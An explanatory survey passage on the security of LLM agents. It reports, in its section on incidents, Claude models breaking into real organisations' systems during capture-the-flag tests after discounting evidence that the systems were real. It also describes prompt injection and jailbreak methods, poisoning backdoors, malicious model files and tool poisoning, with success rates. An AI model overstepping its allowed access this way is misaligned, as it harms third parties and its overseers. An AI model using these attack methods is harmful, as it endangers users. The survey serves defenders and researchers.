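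Early attempts to train models to rank instructions worked poorly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that existing attacks, not adapted to this training, still succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained this way. The paper still recommends defences inside the model as one layer among several, and does not claim that they always fail. That seems right, particularly because this kind of training has improved the most since then.

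One check did hold up against an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups for a model that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Presumably it worked because the developers knew exactly which secrets to look for. It would be much harder to write a filter that recognises an email the user wouldn't have wanted to send.

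### Will some attacks always work?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The danger is that this statement may be false, even though it isn't an instruction to the model. An agent can't process refunds if it ignores every such statement, but it will pay fraudsters if it believes them all.

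Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the head of department really has approved the refund. In the other, an attacker has made the approval up. Let p be the probability that the agent pays. Since the agent has the same information in both cases, p must be the same in both, and so

P(pays the fraudster) + P(refuses the honest claimant) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

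At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. An agent that pays only one in ten fraudulent claims will refuse nine in ten honest claims that look the same. More training can't improve on this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the honest claims from the fraudulent ones.

The proof is correct, so the dispute is about how often an agent will face two situations that it can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that such pairs exist in every deployment, and that better verification can remove them. The agent might look up the approval in the finance system or ask the head of department. It can also refuse to pay on an unverified claim, which sets p to zero and prevents this particular fraud but makes honest claimants wait. The theorem supports the claim that safety will require giving up some convenience and autonomy better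 than it supports the claim that agents will "always fall" for attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that these ambiguous cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but still hard to test.

In their main experiment, an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without verification had permission to summarise mail but not to send any. In 150 scenarios, the original attack emails got it to send something 0.67% of the time. The researchers then had a second model rewrite the emails, with up to 45 tries per scenario, and the success rate rose to 96.7%. Most often, the rewritten email quoted an earlier message in which the user had supposedly told the assistant to reply. Emails written for this assistant also worked unchanged on other assistants 63% to 93% of the time.

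A human secretary who doubted the quoted message would look in the sent mail or ask. The assistant's only tool was for sending email, and its instructions were to act directly and not ask the user. The 96.7% therefore applies to an agent that could not check in either of these ways, though some developers may well build such agents because confirmation requests annoy users.

Clear instructions also made a large difference in a related test without an attacker. The researchers gave agents an email thread containing one request the user had authorised and one that required emailing an outsider without permission. GPT-5.4 emailed the outsider in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user had said beforehand that external mail needed their approval. For the older GPT-5.2, the same instruction reduced the rate from 65% to 12%.

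### The falling success rates

Developers have meanwhile reported large improvements in their models' resistance to attack. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack on an email agent succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) still warned that no model is completely immune, and said it aimed to make attacks harder and costlier.

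The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model's tests, records a larger improvement. The figures below are for models with extended thinking on. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding and graphical-interface tests, and 10 in the browser tests.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, successful attempts | Opus 4.8, scenarios broken | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken | Opus 5 with safeguards, scenarios broken |
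|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

No attacks succeeded in the browser when one safeguard outside the model inspected incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. The Decoder reported this result as a possible solution to the problem. Without the safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

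These results don't refute Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, which concerns the sum of how often an agent does what an attacker wants and how often it refuses an honest request that looks just like an attack. The tests measure only the first. Many test attacks also aim at things that almost no user would want, such as sending private data to a stranger, and newer agents have evidently learned to refuse those. Choi and colleagues found a similar split in agents built on GPT-5.2, where injected instructions worked at most 0.7% of the time but forged data worked up to 50% of the time.

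A low rate also depends on who is attacking. Anthropic ran its coding tests on new models with an attacker that had practised on earlier ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, measures how much the attacker matters. In each of its 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make an agent call an unrelated tool, for example to record somebody's blood pressure while it is booking a tutor. The attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and had 320 tries in total.

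Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 tries in at least 99% of scenarios when the attacking agents ran on a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it withstood the first 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in only 66%. A tester with access only to the weaker attacker could easily have thought the problem was solved. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the stronger attacker's full attack in only 10% of scenarios, and three leading open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) did so in 1% each.

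Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a real product should resist attacks better. Their attacker's goals were also mostly harmless, which left the defending model fewer signs of an attack to detect. But an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps to cause harm, and the results suggest that attacks will improve along with the models that write them.

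People find new attacks too. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke all of them. Developers do fix the weaknesses they know about. By the autumn, according to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In August, though, the researcher Johann Rehberger tried a new attack on the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside firm had run 72 scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00%, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). Rehberger succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

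### When attempts are cheap

Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a benchmark of attacks from human testers. At that rate, an attacker who emails one person will probably fail, but one who sends the same kind of email to 100,000 mailboxes, each with an agent reading it, can expect about 200 successes.

An attacker's average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. The attack is profitable if this is less than what a success is worth to the attacker. If an email costs a tenth of a cent to send and succeeds 0.2% of the time, each success costs 50 cents on average. Making the model ten times as robust raises that to $5, but the attack is still profitable if the mailbox gives access to something worth $100. To make it unprofitable, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to below 0.001%, or one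 in 100,000.

Actual results would probably be more uneven. If 100,000 agents run on the same model with similar settings, each email is likely to fool either many of them or very few. The average could still be 200, but it would come from many attacks that achieve nothing and a few that hit thousands of people. Anthropic's coding tests show some of this clustering. If every attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke 13.

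The calculation also leaves out difficulties that attackers face. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make discovery more likely. After the first reports, a developer can block an attack for everyone. Blocking helps most against mass mailings, and much less against someone who prepares one email for one valuable target and tests it on a private copy of the same agent.

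A company that builds on someone else's model has little influence over p and almost none over c. It has much more control over g, which depends on what the agent can do once an attacker has fooled it.

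## What happens when a program trusts and acts on a model's output?

An attacker who fools a language model controls only the text it produces. In a chat window, that text might mislead the reader. The attacker can do much more if a program runs the text as a command, or uses it to decide which file to open or whom to email.

Few programmers would knowingly run a command that a stranger had typed, but they can easily forget that a stranger may have written part of a model's prompt. The model's output arrives as the result of a function call, like any other value the program computes, so it's easy to treat it as the program's own work.

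### How a question becomes a command

For *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, a 2025 paper that tested models from 2023, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a small job-listing site with a chatbot. A visitor might ask the chatbot for the five best-paid jobs in London. LangChain, a popular framework for building software around language models, puts the question into a longer prompt that describes the tables in the site's database. The model replies with an SQL query. LangChain runs the query on the database and sends the results back to the model, which writes the answer the visitor sees.

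Nothing checks the query before it reaches the database. If the visitor asks the chatbot to delete the table of users, the model writes the command and LangChain runs it. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because the model writes the whole command, not just a value in it.

Pedro and colleagues ran each of their attacks 20 times on GPT-3.5. With LangChain's standard prompt, requests to delete, change or copy out data always worked. The researchers then added a rule to the prompt forbidding changes to the database. Telling the model to ignore its instructions didn't get past this rule, but asking it to play a database assistant that could run any query worked every time.

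Instead of messaging the chatbot, an attacker could post a job advert with hidden instructions. When another user asked about jobs, the chatbot read the advert and replaced a user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker reset the password and take over the account.

All seven models in the study were vulnerable to at least some of the attacks, though GPT-4 required more elaborate prompts. Two hired analysts also attacked five open-source applications installed on the researchers' machines, spending up to three hours each on each application, and found weaknesses in all five. One application, Dataherald, had code that blocked any query that would change data, so the analysts couldn't alter the database, though they could manipulate the application's answers.

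### Old flaws, reached through a model

Some frameworks answer questions about a spreadsheet by asking a model to write Python code and then running it. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 frameworks and found 20 flaws. Of these, 19 allowed remote code execution, which lets an outsider run code on the server.

They then attacked 51 applications that seemed likely to be affected. They ran their own code on 16 and carried out SQL injection on one more. Fourteen of the 16 gave them lasting control of the server, and four gave them full administrator rights. Because the researchers looked for applications that might run code, these figures don't show how common the flaw was among applications in general. Few of the other 34 had good defences. Thirteen malfunctioned during the tests, and ten couldn't run code at all. Only two were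 protected against hostile code, because they ran it in the visitor's browser instead of on the server.

Such an attack can work even when the model behaves correctly. *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, describes an agent with a document search tool. An attacker asks for an ordinary-looking search, and the model correctly chooses the search tool and passes it the search text. The tool then runs part of that text as Python code. A model that is better at resisting prompt injection might still pass the text along, because the user did ask for that search.

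A web browser can also run a model's output as code. Browsers run scripts they find in a page, and in cross-site scripting an attacker gets a script into a page that someone else trusts. Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that DeepSeek's chat page treated the model's output as web-page code. If a prompt made the model write a script, the browser ran the script, which could read the user's login token. The usual remedy is to escape the output so that the browser displays it as text.

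Models can also give attackers a route to software they can't contact directly, such as a program running on a developer's own computer. One such program let coding assistants run Amazon cloud commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. It had a command injection flaw, so anyone who could send it a command could attach a second one. The security firm Snyk showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw by putting an instruction in a shared code file. When the developer asked the assistant to read the file, the model would add the attacker's command to its next legitimate one.

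*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) collects these last two cases and tests another old flaw, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make web requests on their behalf. The test site, TicketOracle, has an assistant that answers questions about concerts using a single tool, which fetches any web address. The site's administrative pages, which can list and delete users, accept requests only from the machine they run on. The assistant runs on that machine too, so it can reach them.

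The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded for each model in April 2026. In the first four attacks, the attacker typed a request into the chat. In the last, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and the model's own instructions included a list of permitted addresses.

| Model | Check for a hidden service | Read user records | Delete or change records | Same, with an empty reply | Planted review, with permitted list |
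|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of model mattered a great deal, since attacks on the same careless application succeeded every time with one model and never with two others. Relying on the model for protection would still be risky, because a model doesn't necessarily refuse the more harmful requests. GPT-oss never read out the user records but carried out the deletion request in all ten trials. The ten trials also shared one conversation, where early refusals may encourage later ones, so zero successful attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it would be from ten separate conversations.

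The list of permitted addresses stopped all the direct attacks, but it was only an instruction to the model. The planted review included a false claim that the list had been extended, and Llama 3.3 acted on it in all ten trials. Without the list, the planted review had succeeded in six. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the extra instructions made Llama easier to attack, though with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. They recommend that the application build each address itself from a concert's identifier. The model could then choose the concert but could not request the administrative pages.

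### Finding the path and closing it

Programmers have long used taint analysis to find injection flaws. A tool marks data from outside the program as tainted, follows it through the code, and warns if it reaches a sensitive operation without a suitable check. A call to a language model breaks this tracking, because the attacker's text goes in as part of the prompt and the model produces new text that may contain all of the attacker's words or none of them. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tries to restore the tracking by predicting which parts of a prompt can pass through the model and reach a sensitive operation.

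*TaintP2X*, a 2026 paper by He, Wang and colleagues, takes a more cautious approach and treats a model's output as tainted whenever an outsider can influence the prompt. Its tool found 27 of 35 known flaws. Across 4,772 open-source projects, the tool reported 101 paths, in 75 projects, from a model's output to a sensitive operation. Seventy-four of the paths ended in code or system commands. Developers had confirmed seven of the reported flaws when the paper appeared, so the 101 paths are better read as places to investigate than as proven vulnerabilities.

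Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead run each agent and send it automatically generated requests, refining them until one triggers a sensitive operation. This takes more work but leaves little doubt about the result. Their tool, AgentFuzz, found 34 previously unknown flaws, all exploitable, in 14 of 20 popular agents. However, it found only seven of He and colleagues' 35 known flaws, partly because it often failed to install and start the application.

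Automatic scanners can also give too much weight to weak checks. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that gives each finding a confidence score and cuts the score by 80% if it finds a recognised check on the data's path. One such check tests only whether a value has the right type, which helps when the program expects a number but doesn't stop hostile text when it expects text. Another difficulty is that a message can influence an agent without any of its words reaching a tool the agent calls. For example, an email that calls an invoice overdue might lead the agent to pay it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a detection tool that looks for this kind of influence as well as copied text, but only after the agent has acted.

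Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* why filtering a model's output tends to be a poor way to fix a flaw. They asked AI repair agents to fix 41 flaws that an attacker could exploit only through a model, and on average the agents fixed about a quarter. In one case, a model could write a database query that used SQL's "attach" command to create files on the server. A repair agent blocked queries containing dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries with "attach" in a name. The human developers used a database feature that refuses the action however the query is worded.

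This approach is better because the developer doesn't need to predict what the model will write. The database can detect exactly when a query would attach a file, just as a browser can safely display any text once the page has escaped it. But this only works for operations the program should never perform, so a mail program can't use it to block sending mail.

### The confused deputy

When a program has permission to do something, the system has to decide for whom the program is acting. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics. That directory also held the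 company's billing records.

One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

According to *The Confused Deputy*, the code that wrote the compiler's output was correct at first. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler wider access, although nobody had changed the code. The same can happen when a developer connects a new tool to an agent that has worked safely for months.

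The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. One remedy is for the customer to open the file first and pass the compiler the open file instead of its name. The operating system then checks the customer's permission when the customer opens the file, so the attack fails.

This remedy works for some uses of language models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor typed, without checking whose order it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so a visitor could try one after another and collect other customers' addresses. The chatbot should have searched only the visitor's own orders. Pedro and colleagues achieve this for generated queries by rewriting them. Suppose user 5 persuades the model to ask for everyone's email address:

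```
SELECT email FROM users
```

The program changes the query before running it:

```
SELECT email FROM
  (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias
```

The inner query runs first and selects only user 5's records, so the outer query can read only those. In one of the attacks on the job site, the researchers told the chatbot that they were user 2. This fails against the rewritten query because the number 5 comes from the login system and the model can't change it.

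A personal assistant is harder to protect. Suppose Anna's agent can read her email and files and send messages from her account. A stranger can't do any of this, but can send Anna an email. If the email causes the model to forward a contract to the stranger, the file system checks whether Anna may read the contract, and the mail server checks whether she may send messages. Both checks succeed. Limiting the agent to Anna's permissions therefore doesn't protect her files from the stranger, though it does stop her from using the agent to read colleagues' files that she isn't allowed to see.

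Tymshare's programmers could distinguish the customer's file name from the compiler's because the two arrived separately. But Anna's agent receives her request and the stranger's email as one text, so when it outputs an instruction to send a message, there is no reliable way to tell whether her words or the stranger's led to it.

Anna can still limit the damage, for example by letting the agent read only one folder, or by having it write drafts that she sends herself. OWASP, which publishes lists of common security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for agents with more freedom than is safe. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match this risk to two long-standing entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of kinds of software flaw. One covers failing to check that a requester is allowed to take an action, and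 the other covers important functions that anyone can use without logging in.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can generally steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send data somewhere the attacker can collect it. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

If an agent lacks any one of these three properties, the theft fails even if the prompt injection works. An agent that reads only public web pages has no private data to steal. If an agent searches company records but never reads anything from outside, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it reads both company records and outside content but can show its answer only to an employee who is already allowed to see those records, the data doesn't reach the attacker. A developer can check for the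 three properties by listing the agent's data and tools, which is much easier than estimating how often a model will resist an attack nobody has tried yet.

The planted review on TicketOracle shows why an attacker also needs a way to receive the data. The agent read the administrative records and included people's addresses and phone numbers in its answer to an ordinary visitor. This was a serious leak, but the data went to the visitor rather than the attacker.

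An attacker could have used the agent's only tool to send out private data, even though the tool seems only to read web pages. To fetch a page, a program has to send the page's address to the server that holds it. If an agent can fetch any address, an attacker can tell it to request a page from the attacker's server and put the private data in the address. A chat window that automatically loads pictures from any address can leak data in the same way.

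The rule covers only theft, so an agent without all three properties can still be dangerous, though developers sometimes assume otherwise. It can delete records or buy something its user didn't want without access to private data or a way to send data to an attacker. Checking a single session may also miss an attack. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a hypothetical web page that makes a visitor's browser save a false payment address in an assistant's memory. The assistant does nothing wrong at the time, but it may use the false address weeks later, when the user asks it to pay a bill.

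The rule also does little to help the developer of an email assistant, which has all three properties by design. Removing any of them would take away something users want. A reasonable compromise might be to let the assistant reply freely to the user's colleagues but require approval before it writes to a new address or opens an unfamiliar link. Users would have to approve some harmless actions, and they may stop reading the requests if there are too many.

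### When nobody is attacking

A model can also misuse its access without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and that the three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration, and that the models were deliberately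 run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed, and judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. The testers had assumed that the environment was isolated, which made it seem less important whether a model would stop if it wasn't. A working block on outside connections would have protected the three organisations whatever the models believed.

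## What do developers take on when they reuse someone else's model, data or add-ons?

Developers also rely on software that other people wrote. In 2014, security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, but didn't check that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 KB, and receive whatever was next to those bytes in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Every server that used an affected version had the flaw, no matter how carefully its own developers had worked.

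Learned components spread in much the same way, because training one takes data and computing power that most developers don't have. Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, found that 13.8% of 27,123 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 used at least one of seven popular pre-trained models. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted about 2.1 million by January 2026. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) classified 100 security advisories and found that 44% involved supply-chain risks, which come from models, data and tools that developers get from others.

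A downloaded model can contain harmful code, and it may also have learned harmful behaviour that does not appear in any line of code. The Heartbleed bug, by contrast, was fixed with a few lines of code that anyone could read. Add-ons for agents bring in code, along with text that the model may follow as instructions.

### Model files that run code

Loading a trained model can run code, even though the model consists mostly of numbers. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building models, has traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. These instructions can include importing a function and calling it.

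Some model files can call functions as they load. This is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but an attacker can choose a function that runs system commands. The attacker's command then runs with the user's permissions while the file is still loading. This weakness is called unsafe deserialisation, after the process of rebuilding objects from stored data, and it has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

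Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no instruction for calling a function. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

PyTorch also has a restricted loader for pickle files, now on by default, that permits only a short list of functions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files and found that the loader would reject at least one model in 15.4% of them. To load such a model, a developer has to extend the list or turn the protection off, and some libraries turn it off without the user's approval. Kellas and colleagues built a more flexible loader that uses a library's source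 code to determine what its models need. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but still rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

Pickle files remain common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later study excluded older repositories, which people still download, so the two figures don't show a decline.

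Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files for suspicious imports, but warns in *Pickle Scanning* that this is "not 100% foolproof". Of the files Qin and colleagues collected, the site had labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. PickleScan, the scanner the site uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless files. Scanners also miss attacks. PickleScan and two others couldn't examine any of a set of malicious files because the files were packaged in ways that PyTorch can open but the scanners can't.

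Qin and colleagues' scanner checks both which functions a file names and how it uses them. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a big improvement, but attackers have had little chance so far to adapt to it.

By April 2025, the security firm Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that its scanner flags any ability to run code, whatever the author intended. The totals therefore show how many models a user has to trust, but not how many are malicious.

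Storing a model's weights in a safe format doesn't help if the repository also contains ordinary Python code. New kinds of model often need such code to define their structure, and users can allow it to run by setting the option "trust_remote_code". In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. They also read more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what this option allows.

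### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so it does well on a test sample. An attacker can put a backdoor into a finished model and share the altered copy, or poison data that someone else will use to train one.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the first method on a system that screens photographs for skin cancer. Its developer would download a pre-trained model that turns pictures into features, then train a classifier on top of it. The attacker picks one patient's photograph as the trigger and adjusts the shared model until the finished system misdiagnoses that patient. The attacker needs the photograph and some similar training data, but doesn't need to know which classifier the developer will use.

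The attack caused the chosen misdiagnosis every time, and changed the results for fewer than 2.5% of other cases. It altered only 3.3% of the model's parameters, each by less than 0.001. (The paper's introduction gives 3.3 per thousand.)

In ordinary code, a reviewer might notice a branch that singled out this patient, but the altered model contains only many tiny changes that act together. Someone with the original file could find these changes easily, but a developer who has only the altered copy has nothing to compare it with.

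Testing doesn't help much either unless the tester can guess the trigger. There are 26^10, or about 141 trillion, strings of ten lower-case letters, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take almost 4,500 years. A tester could search more cleverly, but would still need some idea of what the backdoor does.

### The 250-document experiment

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

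Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The other 36, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as much text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents.

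Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is very high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

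The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 for models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In smaller experiments on other behaviours, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. This attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones.

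The result is strong evidence against measuring this risk in percentages, but the figure of 250 does not apply to every attack or model. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without training the models further. A backdoor that makes an agent send a file to a stranger only in certain circumstances might need many more examples. Many current models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

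Developers normally follow this first stage of training with others that turn the model into a helpful assistant, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive them. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to publish enough pages for 250 to get through the developer's collection and filtering. The difficulty of doing so would depend on the developer.

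### Skills and tool servers

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent to follow when doing a task, often with scripts for it to run. Agents usually run these scripts with all the permissions of the user, who may have approved the skill after reading only a short description. Security researchers showed that a skill described as a tool for making animated pictures could download and run ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

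In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. An automatic scanner and a language model flagged 26.1% of these as having at least one vulnerability. The most common kinds were ways of sending data out (13.3% of skills) and of gaining extra permissions (11.8%). The researchers also found high-severity patterns, which they consider strong signs of malice, in 5.2% of skills.

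The researchers tested their method against 200 skills that people had labelled by hand. About 87% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable by the study's definition, and it found about 83% of the vulnerable ones. But that definition is very broad, covering deliberate theft, careless programming and anything an attacker could misuse, such as installing other software without specifying a version. Even a legitimate tool for testing a company's security would count. The 26.1% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many skills deserve a closer look, but not of how many would harm their users.

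In a follow-up study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how many skills were malicious. They collected 98,380 skills from the same marketplaces a month later. Using pattern matching and a language model, they picked out 4,287 suspicious ones and ran them in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys as bait. They reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. A single actor had made over half of the malicious skills, mostly by imitating known brands.

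This rate is far below the 5.2% in the earlier study, and probably closer to the true rate of malicious skills. It is probably still an underestimate, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and a skill could wait longer or check for a particular user before doing anything harmful. *MalSkills* (2026) used a different method and reports a similar rate, with 400 confirmed malicious skills among 150,108. Of the 400, 262 were in three registries that said they already ran security checks.

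Most of the attacks are simple. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and found that 86.3% included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. This is an old trick, but an agent may be able to do the installation itself.

Tool servers, which connect to agents through MCP, carry a further risk because the operator of a remote server can change its code at any time, whereas a skill is a set of files that a user can inspect and keep. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes reports of servers that behaved well until people trusted them and then changed. A malicious operator can also hide instructions in the server's tool descriptions, which go into the model's prompt, an attack known as tool poisoning. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026),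 an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers found tool poisoning in 5.5% and ordinary security flaws in 7.2%.

Honest operators also make mistakes that leave servers vulnerable. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection. Of these servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access. That may be fine for a server that provides weather forecasts, but not for one that can run commands. Padilla identified 640 working servers in total, and 41.6% of them disappeared within three days, between two of the measurements. An agent's developer can't do much of a security review on a server that may disappear within days.

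### What the available checks cover

Developers can scan what they download, verify the publisher's signature, and read provenance records of where it came from and how it was made, but none of these checks covers everything.

| Check | Model file | Learned behaviour | Skills and tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Finds many files that run code, with some misses and false alarms | Code scanners don't examine it | Finds suspicious code and instructions, but misses some |
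| Signing | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals later tampering, but not a backdoor already present | Can protect a skill's files, but not a remote server's behaviour |
| Provenance records | Can show who built the file and how | Can show the training data and original model | Can show the author, source and version |

Signing matters more for models than for most software because, as Google (2025) puts it, models are "an uninspectable collection of weights". *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common standard. For every file in the model, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. It then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can check that the files still match their hashes and that the expected publisher signed them. NVIDIA's *Bringing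 Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

A signature would expose the altered skin-cancer model if the attacker passed it off as the original publisher's work. It wouldn't help if the publisher was the attacker, or if the developer accepted a copy that a stranger had signed under their own name.

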